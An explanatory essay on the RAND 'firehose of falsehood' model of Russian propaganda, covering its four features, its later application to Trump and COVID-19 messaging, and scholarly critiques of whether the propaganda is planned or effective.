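# The "Firehose of Falsehood" after 2016: How Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews's Propaganda Model Was Used and Criticised

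## What Paul and Matthews argued in 2016

In July 2016, Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, two social scientists at the RAND Corporation, proposed the "firehose of falsehood" as a model of Russian propaganda. Propaganda here means the systematic promotion of a point of view, using material that may be true, partly true or false. In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, Paul and Matthews (2016) identified four features of Russian propaganda: it comes in high volume through many channels; it is rapid, continuous and repetitive; it has no commitment to truth; and it has no commitment to consistency. The name refers only to the volume and the falsehood. Commentators later applied the term beyond Russia, to American politics, COVID-19 and AI.

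RAND is a non-profit American research institution that does much of its work for the US government. A Pentagon office, the Combating Terrorism Technical Support Office, sponsored Paul and Matthews's work. Paul had written on counterinsurgency and information operations, and Matthews on political psychology and hostility between groups. They dated the change in Russian methods to the 2008 incursion into Georgia, "if not before", saw it in full during the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and found the new methods still in use in Ukraine and Syria. They thought some of the approach was old, because Soviet propagandists had also tried to obscure events and to get people to serve Moscow's interests without noticing. The new elements, in their view, were the internet, social media and the mix of professional and amateur journalism.

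Western government and defence guidance told communicators to be truthful and credible and never to contradict themselves. The works Paul and Matthews cite for this standard advice include a 2011 book by Paul. Russia ignored the advice and seemed to be having some success anyway, so Paul and Matthews turned to experimental psychology to find out how.

### Volume and speed

The volume feature covers text, video, audio and still images, on television and radio as well as online. RT, the state broadcaster formerly known as Russia Today, had a budget of more than $300 million a year and claimed over a billion page views, a figure Paul and Matthews qualify with "if true". They also describe dozens of proxy news sites that hide or play down their link to Russia, and a large force of paid trolls who post under false names in forums and comment sections and attack people who disagree.

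Quantity can persuade partly because people assume that separate sources have looked at the matter from separate angles. Experiments by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty in the 1980s found that several sources persuade better than one, especially when each gives a different argument for the same conclusion. Joseph Alba and Howard Marmorstein found in 1987 that when consumers care little about a subject, the number of arguments can influence them more than the quality. People also trust a message more when it comes from someone like themselves, so a troll has good reason to pose as a neighbour. Even when it persuades no one, a large volume of messages takes up attention and drowns out competing ones.

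Paul and Matthews cited a former troll who said that staff worked around the clock in 12-hour shifts, and that each person had a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters per shift. Meeting the quota meant writing at least 27,000 characters, or one comment every five minutes and twenty seconds without a break.

The figure comes from one man, Marat Burkhard, a blogger who had spent two months at the "Internet Research" centre in St Petersburg. The US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty interviewed him for *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*. His department of twenty posted on the municipal forums of Russian towns, in teams of three. One troll played a villain who criticised the authorities, another answered him with a picture, and a third answered with a link. The three together used the several-sources effect that Harkins and Petty had studied.

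Burkhard told RFE/RL that he thought "real people don't bother reading any of it at all". His team also had to work fixed keywords into its comments for search engines, and after one day's assignment the topic rose quickly to the top of Yandex, the Russian search engine. Part of the aim may therefore have been to raise a topic's search ranking rather than to change readers' minds. He said other departments targeted the CNN and BBC websites, but he had never worked in those departments. Paul and Matthews give the quota as if it held for every troll, but Burkhard was describing the output demanded in one department, which wrote for Russians.

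Propagandists who don't check facts can publish quickly. Paul and Matthews write that Russian outlets are often the first to report an event, and just as often the first to report one that never happened. The outlets also revive old stories after others have debunked them. In January 2016, one such story was circulating again, claiming that the Polish president was insisting that Ukraine return former Polish territory.

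Two psychological findings underlie this feature. People tend to retain the first account they hear of a subject and favour it over a later, conflicting one. They also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect and extends to urban legends and other preposterous stories. Familiarity also makes people process an argument less carefully, and they often fail to tell a weak one from a strong one. Propaganda that arrives quickly can therefore make the first impression, while volume and repetition make it familiar.

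### Falsehood and contradiction

Paul and Matthews argue that Russian propaganda lacks a commitment to truth, though they write that it often contains "a significant fraction of the truth". Some of it is invented, such as the chemical explosion in Louisiana reported by a 2014 social media campaign. Some of it cites credible sources for claims they did not make. RT reported that the blogger Eliot Higgins had analysed footage suggesting that Syrian rebels carried out the chemical attacks of 21 August 2013, when he had concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

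The model departs furthest from the old advice here, and it relies most on psychology. Paul and Matthews first cite the sleeper effect, in which people discount a claim from a source they distrust, but later remember the claim, forget the source and stop discounting it. False information that people first took as valid can also keep shaping their reasoning after a retraction. When people are not thinking hard, they judge credibility by surface signs that psychologists call peripheral cues, such as a studio, a news format or a guest introduced as an expert. Evidence makes a claim more persuasive even when the evidence is false, and in simulated trials people found witnesses more credible when they supplied trivial details. Paul and Matthews worried about RT and its sister outlet Sputnik because they look like news.

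Russian propaganda is inconsistent because different channels carry different themes or give different accounts of the same disputed event, and because a single channel will drop a story that has failed and take up another, "not necessarily more plausible". Some of the research Paul and Matthews cite shows that contradiction damages a source when people scrutinise its messages, but they argue that audiences overlook it under certain conditions. A change of story can even make a source more persuasive if there seems to be a good reason for it, such as new information, and a source that appears to have weighed several views can inspire more confidence. Many sources and the right surface cues of credibility may also offset the inconsistency. Paul and Matthews are less sure that one prominent leader could contradict himself with as little damage.

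Their main example is Malaysia Airlines flight 17 (MH17), which came down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Paul and Matthews say in two sentences that Russian sources had offered numerous theories about who shot it down and how, few of them plausible. They cite one news story, from four days after the crash. That day, according to Business Insider's *Russia's Military Has A Very Different Idea About What Happened To MH17*, the Russian defence ministry argued that the airliner had left its route while a Ukrainian warplane flew overhead, and that Ukraine had Buk anti-aircraft missile systems in the area.

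By the first anniversary of the crash, RFE/RL's *MH17 Downing* listed a supposed Spanish air-traffic controller called Carlos who had seen Ukrainian jets, a former rebel commander who said that the bodies on the plane were "not fresh", and a theory that Ukraine had been aiming at Vladimir Putin's aircraft. The list also includes foreign conspiracy bloggers and a guest on Iranian television, so not all of it can be attributed to Moscow.

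Toler, writing for the investigative group Bellingcat, looked only at claims from Russian officials, state-funded media and the state company that makes the Buk, and still found contradictions. On 19 July 2015 the state news programme *Vesti* ran an eleven-minute report that began by saying a Ukrainian Buk had destroyed the plane. Nine minutes in, it switched to a Ukrainian pilot in an Su-25 fighter, then immediately to an Israeli air-to-air missile, without trying to reconcile the three accounts. In 2016 the defence ministry, which had announced a Ukrainian aircraft two years earlier, presented new radar data that showed none. By 2017 official sources had settled on the Ukrainian Buk, but Toler found no explicit retraction of the fighter claim.

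So MH17 illustrates the feature better than Paul and Matthews's two sentences do, but it is a much weaker example of the method succeeding. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk had hit the plane, according to BBC's *Conspiracy Files*. On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing and for the further suffering that its continued denials had caused the families, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). In November 2026 Russia was still using a case at the International Court of Justice to accuse the investigators and courts of bias, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). But judges spend years on the evidence, so they are among the audiences least likely to be persuaded by such a method.

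### How much they claimed

Paul and Matthews state without qualification that Russian propaganda has these four features. They support this mostly with journalism and the work of people who collect Russian falsehoods. They are more cautious in explaining why it succeeds. Their subtitle is "Why It Might Work and Options to Counter It". They call their review of the psychology "concise, but not exhaustive", write that Russia "seems to have enjoyed some success", and begin their advice with "If the Russian approach to propaganda is effective". They don't measure the propaganda's effect on any audience. The paper includes no survey of RT's viewers and no before-and-after comparison of opinion in Ukraine or Germany.

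Paul and Matthews argue by analogy. Russia uses certain techniques, and similar techniques have made messages more persuasive in experiments, so Russia's messages may be more persuasive too. This holds only if results from mock trials, consumer ratings and message boards also apply to people forming opinions about a war, and if those people have encountered the propaganda. Paul and Matthews partly allow for this when they write that volume persuades "all other things being equal", but they do not say how much other conditions might differ.

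Paul and Matthews are less cautious in places. Their abstract refers to "the surprising success of the Russian propaganda model" as though it were established. In the main text they write that the proportion of falsehoods an audience accepts "actually increases over time". They deduce this from the sleeper effect and cite nobody who had tested it by tracking people's memories of Russian stories. By December 2016, Paul had dropped the "might" altogether. He told an audience in Pittsburgh that the question behind the research was "Why does this work?", according to RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016).

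Paul and Matthews have two outcomes in mind when they say that this propaganda "works". One is persuasion, where people come to believe what the propagandist tells them. The other is confusion, where people end up believing no version in particular and truthful reporting gets lost in the noise. Almost all the psychology in the paper concerns persuasion. The paper says little about confusion beyond the point that a high volume of messages drowns out competing ones.

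The rival stories about MH17 look different depending on whether the Russian government wanted to persuade people or confuse them. If it wanted people to believe that a Su-25 shot down the plane, the stories about a Buk and an Israeli missile were a handicap, and Paul and Matthews need all their offsetting factors to explain why it was not a crippling one. But contradictory stories were the way to achieve its aim if it only wanted people to give up on finding out what happened. In Pittsburgh, Paul leaned towards confusion. RAND's account of the talk compares the MH17 theories to a "chaff cloud", after the metal strips that aircraft release to blind radar, and quotes Paul reversing a proverb: "A falling tide sinks all boats." When most sources deserve distrust, people discount the few good ones as well. A poll showing that hardly anyone believed the Su-25 story would count against the persuasion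 claim but not the confusion claim.

### Squirt guns and raincoats

The advice at the end of the paper follows from the psychology and begins with pessimism about fact-checking. If first impressions stick and retractions seldom undo them, a correction that arrives later and in smaller volume is unlikely to work. In an often-quoted line, Paul and Matthews advise against expecting to counter the firehose of falsehood "with the squirt gun of truth". They still want some refutation, and they say it is more effective to warn people when they first meet the falsehood, to repeat the correction, and to supply an alternative account, because taking away a false explanation leaves a gap that people want to fill. For example, telling someone that no Ukrainian fighter was there does less than telling them what did hit the plane.

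Paul and Matthews expected more from forewarning than from refutation, though they called it only "perhaps more effective". Forewarning means telling people about a falsehood or a manipulative technique before they meet it. It is the raincoat in their metaphor because it reduces the effect of falsehoods without stopping them. It can be done by getting the true account out first, so that the falsehood has to displace what people already know, or by showing audiences how Russian propagandists try to manipulate them, whatever the story. Getting the truth out first is difficult because, as Paul and Matthews noted, making up facts takes less time than verifying them. Nobody could have published the truth about MH17 before the crash, and rival stories were circulating within hours. Teaching people about the techniques does not depend on getting the facts out first. Paul and Matthews put both forms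 of forewarning at the top of their summary list of recommendations.

Paul and Matthews next propose countering the effects of propaganda rather than the messages themselves. If a campaign aims to make citizens of NATO countries less willing to respond to Russian aggression, for example, governments could strengthen that willingness by building solidarity with the threatened allies, without mentioning the campaign. In the paper's metaphor, they should point their own stream at whatever the firehose is aimed at. This approach lets governments ignore propaganda whose effects do not matter to them. A related proposal is that they compete by putting out more persuasive information of their own in support of US and NATO objectives.

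Last, they suggest reducing the flow of propaganda. The measures range from strictly enforcing social media companies' terms of service to jamming and cyber operations, with military measures reserved for active hostilities or an escalating information war. This fits poorly with their earlier observation that taking one channel off the air achieves little when there are so many others. Shutting off many channels at once might work better, but it raises the problem of censorship, which came up at the Pittsburgh talk. RAND quotes Paul as conceding that "it's really tough for us" because Americans are "the 'freedom of information' society".

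## How the phrase spread to American politics and the pandemic

Paul and Matthews published their paper during an American presidential campaign. By mid-October, Paul himself had linked the model to the campaign, and an Australian journalist had applied it to one of the candidates. When COVID-19 arrived, researchers already had a name for the mix of stories Russian outlets were spreading about the virus.

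### The 2016 election

In September 2016, Paul and William Courtney, a former US ambassador to Kazakhstan and Georgia, linked Russian propaganda to American politics in RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve*. They wrote that Russian propagandists were at work "across a wide front" while Washington investigated alleged Russian hacking of American political systems, but they drew no further connection between the two. Their examples were Ukraine, MH17, doping at the Sochi Olympics, a false story of a gang rape in Germany and the invented chemical accident in Louisiana, none of which concerned the election.

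Paul and Courtney also explained the contradictions a little differently. They wrote that the goal of making inconsistent claims "is to see which gain acceptance with various audiences". On this account, the propagandist does want people to believe something, but finds out by trial and error what they will believe. As a remedy, they wanted the State Department to publish annual reports on foreign governments' dishonest propaganda, as it does on human rights, and to name RT and Sputnik in them.

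Trump had won the election by the time Paul spoke in Pittsburgh on 7 December. Paul thought Russia had probably tried to influence the result but said its aim was unclear. According to RAND, he suggested that the Russians may not have wanted to help either candidate, but only to "create a little mayhem" by undermining American democracy or making the election closer and less legitimate.

Some of what Russia did in 2016 fits the model well. Trolls from the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg ran a Facebook page called "Secured Borders", on which they posed as American activists, called immigrants "scum" and praised Trump's position on immigration. It had more than 133,000 followers when it closed, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Lies Have Grown Far More Frequent—and More Dangerous*. The hacking of the Democratic National Committee fits much less well, because leaking real emails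 requires neither falsehood nor contradiction. US intelligence agencies said that Russian agents had stolen the emails and passed them to WikiLeaks.

Paul could not determine the Russians' aim, which affects whether their messages should have been consistent. Someone trying to elect Trump would want to favour him throughout, while someone trying to cause mayhem could back several sides at once. Jennifer Kavanagh, a RAND researcher who studied the declining role of facts in American public life, took the second view, though like Paul she was inferring the motive from the messages. She told Mother Jones that "the Russians don't care what our immigration policy is", only that it divides people.

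### The label moves to Trump

On 12 October 2016, Chris Zappone wrote in the Sydney Morning Herald about the Trump campaign's "firehose of falsehoods". His headline claimed only "parallels with Russian propaganda". In August 2017, Denise Clifton took the comparison further in a Mother Jones article about Trump's "nonstop lies". Nine days later, Milbank (2017) joked in the newspaper article *White House proficient at Russian-style propaganda* that Trump's most loyal base was the 144 million people of the Russian Federation.

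Clifton applied the model in more detail than most who used the phrase. In a second article, in September 2018, she gave examples of each of its four features. For volume, she cited the Washington Post's count of 1,451 false or misleading statements by Trump from June to August 2018, more than 15 a day, and 125 on 7 September alone. For repetition, she noted that he had said 49 times that work on the border wall had started. For disregard for truth, she cited his use of alarming percentages about child migrants when illegal crossings were near their lowest level in four decades. For inconsistency, she noted that he and his officials had changed their account of the policy of separating migrant families 14 times before he ended it.

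Her evidence for volume and repetition is strong, but her evidence for contradiction is weaker. Trump was consistent when he made the same false claim about the wall 49 times. The family separations are a better example of contradiction, although several officials were speaking, and governments defending an unpopular policy often change their story. The channels she cites are tweets, news conferences and rallies, all of which carried statements by Trump himself.

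The critic Michiko Kakutani used the phrase in 2018 as a chapter title in *The Death of Truth*, a book about falsehood "in the age of Trump". That September, Raw Story's *'Truth decay'* (2018) summarised Clifton's second article under a headline about a think tank explaining "Trump's terrifying 'firehose of falsehoods'". Clifton, not RAND, had made the comparison. Kavanagh, the RAND researcher she interviewed, regarded Trump as a symptom of a problem that had been growing since the early 2000s.

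In *The "Firehosing" Propaganda Technique*, the transcript of a video about Trump and Putin, Paul says he never thought the model would be "anything that anyone would think about applying to American politics". He says his concern is foreign intervention.

After Trump lost the 2020 election, the phrase came back into use, with the emphasis on contradiction. Vice's *Trump Spent Thanksgiving Weekend on a Misinformation Spree* (2020) reported that Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had told CNN that Trump was running a "classic Russian-style disinfo campaign" meant to confuse people by pushing out as many stories as possible. CNN's Brian Stelter put "firehose of falsehood" in a headline the next day. Linvill and Warren (2020) made a separate claim about tone, which is not one of the model's four features. *Trump's Tweets Attacking the Election Echo Russian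 Trolls* found that tweets from Trump and his inner circle were close in tone to Russian disinformation.

### What 30,573 claims can show

The Washington Post's fact-checkers counted 30,573 false or misleading claims in Trump's first term, about 21 a day. The figure is good evidence of volume, and also of repetition because the Post counted repeated claims. It can't show what Trump intended, because the total could be the same whether he was lying according to a plan, didn't care whether he was right, or believed everything he said.

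In *Beyond Fact-Checking*, Davis and Sinnreich tried to infer intent from the wording of Donald Trump's tweets. They used regression to predict from a tweet's language and composition whether its claim was true or false. If his false claims were worded differently from his true ones, he may well have known which were false. They found significant evidence of intent behind most of the false claims and proposed using the word "lie" where the regression and an ordinary fact-check agree. But the wording could also differ for other reasons, for example if more of the false claims were attacks on opponents. Even an intent to deceive people about the size of a tax cut, say, would not show a plan to confuse the country.

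Several people who accept the description doubt that Trump had a plan. Kanefield, in *The Firehose of Falsehoods and the Leadership Principle*, writes that Putin perfected the method but that it "seems to come naturally to Trump". *Trump's Lies vs. Your Brain*, from the University of Michigan, says that he seems to lie "for the pure joy of it". The description can still fit, because a speaker can lack any commitment to truth or consistency without having decided to. But both readings weaken the comparison with a state that pays trolls to work in shifts.

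### One named speaker

Paul and Matthews had already seen a difficulty with applying the model to a leader. They wrote that it was unclear how inconsistencies accumulate for a single prominent figure, and gave the example of Putin, who first denied that the "little green men" in Crimea were Russian soldiers and later admitted that they were. Viewers may attribute conflicting reports on RT to different journalists, but Putin had contradicted himself. This was unlikely to help his credibility, though Paul and Matthews thought people might expect so little honesty from politicians that it made little difference.

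The same difficulty is greater with Trump, because much of the psychology in the paper depends on claims coming from many sources or on people forgetting the source. The sleeper effect is unlikely to help him, since few people forget that a claim came from the president. The illusory truth effect applies best to him, since it needs only repetition, which one person can supply.

Masha Gessen, a Russian-American journalist who appears in the same video as Paul, avoids the problem by arguing in *The "Firehosing" Propaganda Technique* that Putin and Trump tell obvious lies to show that reality does not constrain them. Being caught does not hurt such a speaker, because the audience is supposed to notice. This explains the shamelessness better than persuasion does, but it is a new theory rather than an application of Paul and Matthews's model, because it does not depend on trolls, proxy sites,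 or anyone believing the lie or being confused by it.

The model fits Trump better when he is considered together with the media and supporters around him. Media Matters' *Trump White House moves from lies to authoritarian-style propaganda* describes how Fox News, dozens of right-wing websites and AM talk radio treat White House claims as fact. Supporters therefore hear the claims both from Trump and from what looks like news. For Defense One's *The Billion-Dollar Disinformation Campaign to Reelect the President* (2020), a reporter opened a Facebook account and "liked" the campaign's official pages. Facebook's algorithm then steered him towards the commentator Ann Coulter, Fox Business and fan pages such as "In Trump We Trust". He also joined private groups for devoted supporters, one of which seemed to screen applicants.

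Trump's claims spread through many channels, some of them hard for outsiders to examine. The model describes a propagandist with outlets at its disposal, but many of these outlets made their own decisions. The Russian government funded RT and concealed its links to other sites. Fox News, by contrast, does not belong to the White House, a fan page may really be run by fans, and Trump's allies mostly repeated him openly and for their own reasons. The effect on a listener could still be similar.

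### Flooding the zone and the Gish gallop

In 2018 Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, said that the press was Trump's real adversary and that the way to deal with it was to "flood the zone with shit". Flooding the zone means overwhelming the press and public with more statements or actions than they can follow. It requires volume and speed, but the statements need not be false or the actions contradictory, although commentators often treat the phrase as another name for the firehose of falsehood. In February 2025, when Trump was rapidly signing executive orders, a public relations executive told the television station WUSA9 that the pace was meant to keep any one order from standing out.

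Falsehoods and a flood of genuine orders can go together. The Nation (2026) quoted Bannon's remark in an article about Trump's lies, and Trump has produced many of both. Fact-checkers can in principle answer the falsehoods, but a newsroom facing forty genuine orders has to decide which ones matter.

A Gish gallop is a debating tactic named after the creationist Duane Gish. The speaker makes so many weak or false points that an opponent doesn't have time to answer them all, because rebutting a point takes longer than making it. The historian Heather Cox Richardson used the term for Trump's performance in the televised debate of 27 June 2024. The term describes a debate better than "firehose of falsehood" does, because a Gish gallop requires only one speaker, one opponent and a time limit. It doesn't require other channels, and the points may all support the same conclusion.

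### Objections to the comparison

Trump's defenders mostly dispute the falsehoods rather than the model. His press secretary Sarah Sanders accused the news media of dishonesty, and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani said that "truth isn't truth". From the left, an article in The Nation objected that Trump's behaviour, despite the breadth of his falsehoods, was "anything but novel at a fundamental level", because George W. Bush and Dick Cheney had taken the country to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

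Ned Resnikoff said in WNYC Studios' *Trump's Reality Distortion Field* that the Bush administration's lies were disciplined and aimed at a particular result, while many of Trump's contradict each other and leave people with nothing fixed to argue about. A writer for Common Dreams likewise wrote that earlier presidents generally built cover stories or left enough doubt for a lie to pass as a mistake.

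The four features support Resnikoff here. The case for the Iraq war had volume and repetition, but it was largely one story, and its proponents worked to make it believable. The Nation's point about harm still stands, because this one consistent falsehood led to a war that cost more than a trillion dollars, even though it was not a firehose.

### COVID-19

During the pandemic, one of the people who coined the phrase used it about Russia again. In *Superspreaders of Malign and Subversive Information on COVID-19*, a qualitative, exploratory study for RAND, Matthews, Migacheva and Brown (2021) examined what Russia-linked and China-linked outlets told American audiences about the virus from January to July 2020. They gathered messages from three tracking databases and their own searches of English-language outlets, checked the claims, and recorded 80 entries for Russia and 37 for China. They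 also considered each message's possible purpose and effect.

Russia-linked outlets variously claimed that the United States had made the virus to weaken China or Russia, that the danger was exaggerated so that the government could take away Americans' rights, and that drug companies were suppressing cheap cures. One RT opinion show called for socialised medicine in one episode and condemned America as a socialist country "with all the handouts" in another. From mid-April the outlets shifted their focus from conspiracy theories to American failures, and in late May and June they published less about the virus as they turned to the racial justice protests. Matthews and her co-authors concluded that the overall goal was to destabilise the United States.

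China-linked outlets also blamed the United States for the virus and mocked its response. But state television, the news agency Xinhua and Chinese diplomats mostly gave the same account, that China had handled the pandemic well, and Matthews and colleagues judged that the main goal was to protect China's image. Russia's messages fit the model's four features. China's were also numerous and some were false, but they contradicted each other much less than Russia's did.

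This supports the model, but not independently. Matthews co-wrote the 2016 paper, Paul was one of the study's two reviewers, and the study cites that paper when it describes Russia's varied messages. One of the three databases covered only Russian disinformation, and 80 entries tend to look more varied than 37 anyway. The researchers did not measure how far the messages spread or whether anyone believed them.

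The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, reached two different conclusions about China in 2021. In March it reviewed the existing literature and reported that Chinese tactics had "converged" with the firehose model in 2020, including the use of conflicting conspiracy theories. By December its researchers had collected 144,207 English-language texts from Russian and Chinese state sources and found the Chinese ones remarkably consistent, and CEPA called the convergence one of the biggest misconceptions of 2020. CEPA later updated the March report but still described convergence, which it said had continued into 2022.

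The two can be reconciled because China used some firehose tactics on the subject that embarrassed it most, the origin of the virus, and kept to one line elsewhere. Chinese officials and media spread several incompatible theories about where the virus came from, and these attracted attention. When the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian shared a claim from a pro-Kremlin site that it came from America, at least a dozen embassies amplified it. Most of the remaining output was about how well China was doing. The December study is better evidence about the bulk of the output, although its computer analysis sorted texts by topic and emotional tone and did not count contradictions.

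The same study found that the most common Russian content about COVID-19 was plain updates on cases and deaths, with figures generally in line with mainstream estimates. CEPA interprets this as a way of winning trust before introducing political messages. Paul and Matthews had allowed that Russian propaganda could contain a fair amount of truth, but a reader who knew only the phrase "firehose of falsehood" would not expect so much accurate information.

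### A firehose with nobody holding it

Lucky Tran had already applied the term to vaccines in the Guardian in November 2019, shortly before the pandemic, under a headline that described firehosing as "the systemic strategy that anti-vaxxers are using". Anti-vaccine campaigners repeat large numbers of discredited claims on many channels, but the movement has no central director, and many of its members believe what they say. If one campaigner calls the coronavirus a hoax and another calls it a bioweapon, they may just disagree, whereas the contradictory claims about MH17 came from one government and its media.

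Russia's own messages about vaccines fit the model much more closely. CEPA describes how Russia cultivated anti-vaccine campaigners for a decade, then campaigned to sell its Sputnik V vaccine to the world. State broadcasters told Russians to wear masks and get vaccinated while criticising the same precautions abroad. Some of this seems to have backfired, since the attacks on Western vaccines also made Russians more hesitant about vaccination. Russia may have contributed little to vaccine hesitancy in America, which Matthews and her co-authors thought probably stemmed from domestic disinformation and inconsistent public health advice.

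Writers who borrowed the phrase were most likely to keep the ideas of volume and falsehood, because both are in the name. Sometimes they left out even falsehood, as in a Wired headline of August 2021 about China aiming its "propaganda firehose" at the BBC. They were more likely to leave out the disguised sources and the contradictions, which some of the 2016 advice depends on. For example, telling readers that Moscow secretly owns a news site may put them on their guard, but naming the president as the source of a presidential statement does not, because they already know who made it.

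## Whether the model describes Russian practice and whether such propaganda works

People who use "firehose of falsehood" as a warning usually have an argument in mind as well as a description. The argument has four premises:

1. Russian propaganda has the four features that Paul and Matthews described.
2. The Russian state combines these features deliberately, as a strategy.
3. Laboratory experiments show that such features make messages more persuasive.
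4. What happens in the laboratory also happens to real audiences.

From these it seems to follow that the propaganda works, and that refutation alone cannot answer it.

Paul and Matthews assert only the first premise without hedging, and they say little about strategy. They write that the propagandists "are working to accomplish something" and that RT deliberately looks like a news channel, but they don't discuss who decides what RT broadcasts or whether anyone chose to be inconsistent. Paul went further in a December 2016 talk. According to RAND's account, he described the campaign as ingenious and thought the Russians were playing a long game.

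Within three months of the paper's publication, William Dunkerley (2016) criticised it in *Americans Should Be Scared Stiff of Russian Propaganda According to Rand Report*. He quoted Sergey Panasenko, a former editor-in-chief of a Russian business publication and former executive at a Moscow advertising agency. Panasenko thought many of the paper's observations were correct but of no practical use, because Paul and Matthews never showed that Russian propaganda was effective enough to be a serious problem. Dunkerley agreed, and accused Paul and Matthews of using a propaganda technique themselves by treating a nonexistent problem as a real threat.

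Panasenko was right that the paper contains no such proof. Dunkerley had no more evidence that the problem did not exist than Paul and Matthews had that it was serious, and he overlooked their "if". Still, both critics named Paul and Matthews, while the academic critics below dispute the wider view that the Kremlin runs a coordinated propaganda machine that can influence foreign opinion.

### How much of it is false

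Volume, speed and contradiction are easy to find in Russian coverage of the Salisbury poisonings. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia fell ill in the English city of Salisbury. The prime minister, Theresa May, announced that the poison was Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. In the next 13 days RT and Sputnik published 20 narratives about Novichok, 15 of them in the first four days, according to J-Source, a Canadian website about journalism. The two outlets variously claimed that there was no proof anyone had used Novichok in Salisbury, that the poison definitely wasn't Novichok, and that the Novichok programme had never existed.

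Each article reported its claim straight and attributed it to someone presented as an expert, so a reader who saw only one would have noticed nothing odd. The contradictions appeared only when researchers compared the articles, which had nothing in common except the claim that Russia was innocent. King's College London's *Weaponising news* has a chapter on this coverage called "Flooding the Zone", but "firehose of falsehood" describes it better, since the 20 narratives could not all be true.

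Salisbury may be an extreme case, though. In *Russia, Disinformation, and the Liberal Order*, a book about RT, Hutchings, Tolz and colleagues (2024) write that the channel sometimes broadcast outright falsifications before 2022 but that these "did not predominate". RT could mislead people with accurate facts by framing them badly or leaving out the context. It could even use balanced reports to win an audience's trust. In *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, Cirone and Hobbs (2022) found that Russian troll accounts also posted apolitical content during the 2016 campaign, much as autocratic governments do on social media at home. Such posts might distract people from politics without making any claim.

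None of this contradicts the model, which allows for some true content. But judging RT by the proportion of its statements that are false would miss most of what these researchers object to.

### Whether anyone planned the contradictions

The premise about strategy is more doubtful. Stephen Hutchings, a professor of Russian studies at Manchester, argued in 2018 that to understand Russian propaganda, people must first discard the idea of a coordinated media machine under Kremlin control. He pointed out that Mark Galeotti had apologised for coining the term "Gerasimov Doctrine" for Russia's supposed master plan of hybrid warfare. Galeotti explained that he had meant it as a convenient label for practices that served similar goals, but did not think anyone had deliberately coordinated them.

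In Hutchings's account, leading television journalists write the state's narratives together with the Kremlin and have some freedom to depart from them. The elite above them is often split. In 2017, the centenary of the Russian Revolution, state media took months to settle on a negative account of the Bolsheviks because military, Orthodox and journalistic factions were each promoting their own version. The state also contracts work out and can't always control the result. A digital activist commissioned to make viral videos praising Putin later produced some that were distinctly ambivalent about the Putin cult.

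Hutchings and colleagues tested this account on the Salisbury case by following RT and Channel 1, a leading domestic channel, from March to September 2018. The British authorities released few facts, and did so slowly, so journalists everywhere speculated. The Russian broadcasters had little news of their own and mostly reported on the British media. Nearly every Channel 1 talk show opened with a critical survey of British coverage.

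RT and Channel 1 then inverted the British claims. When British outlets listed earlier murders of Russian defectors in Britain, for example, the two broadcasters cited the same murders ironically, as a sign of British prejudice against Russia. A broadcaster that works like this has to find a new answer whenever the British story changes, and its answers may contradict one another without anyone planning it. Hutchings and colleagues conclude that this constant recalibration leads Russian media to produce "multiple, and inevitably often contradictory, accounts".

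The two broadcasters also differed partly because RT was subject to British broadcasting law. Channel 1's reporters directly blamed British, American and Ukrainian politicians or intelligence services. RT's journalists usually left the accusations to their guests and relied on sarcasm, because RT had a British licence to protect and the regulator, Ofcom, could punish it for partiality. A comparison that overlooks this could mistake the difference for Moscow testing different messages on Russians and foreigners.

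In September Margarita Simonyan, RT's editor-in-chief, interviewed the two men whom Britain had named as suspects. They said they had come as tourists, and hardly anyone believed them. Channel 1 gave the interview very little coverage and abruptly dropped a subject it had discussed almost every day for six months. The state channel Rossiya went on asserting Russia's innocence for the rest of the month. Hutchings and colleagues attribute Channel 1's silence to its journalists. That is plausible, but the coverage would have looked the same if the journalists had been ordered from above to drop the subject.

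The critics' own evidence also includes a good deal of coordination. The journalists had to support the official denial, whatever they privately thought. RT took up the mocking hashtags #Russiadidit and #highlylikely on the same day as the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and the book describes Simonyan's interview as open collaboration with Russian intelligence. *Broadcasting agitainment*, an earlier paper by Teper and the book's co-author Vera Tolz, describes "a new media strategy" on the two main television channels in Putin's third presidential term. The critics therefore accept that the Russian state has media strategies, but deny that it scripts everything.

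Paul and Matthews can accept most of this. The four features in their model describe the output, so anyone can check for them by counting channels or comparing stories, without knowing who gave the orders. "No commitment to consistency" does not require a plan, since broadcasters who improvise will contradict each other unless somebody stops them. The Salisbury coverage suggests that the state fixed the conclusion that Russia was innocent but left journalists fairly free to choose how to reach it.

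Paul and Matthews advise countering the effect that propagandists want instead of their messages, which is sensible if they want a particular effect. But if RT's reporters were answering that morning's British headlines, they may have had no aim beyond denial, and an analyst looking for a deeper one could easily invent it. In their Salisbury study, Hutchings and colleagues found that larger gaps in official information left more room for other people's stories. This suggests a simpler remedy, which is to publish what is known sooner.

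### Whether it changes minds or votes

The fourth premise fails if real audiences rarely see the propaganda or ignore it. Gavin Wilde, in *From Panic to Policy*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that Americans have long overestimated how much foreign propaganda can influence them. He criticises this fear in general and traces it to the 1920s, when writers such as Walter Lippmann assumed that the media directly and powerfully influenced a gullible public. Later scholars mocked the idea as the "hypodermic needle" model. The sociologist Joseph Klapper, for instance, argued that the media mostly reinforce existing attitudes.

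For more recent evidence, Wilde cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who holds that people ignore most attempts to persuade them, whether by advertisers, politicians or propagandists. He also cites research on the 2020 American election that found large changes to people's experience of Facebook and Instagram did not significantly alter their attitudes or polarisation. Finally, he notes that the American military spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed success.

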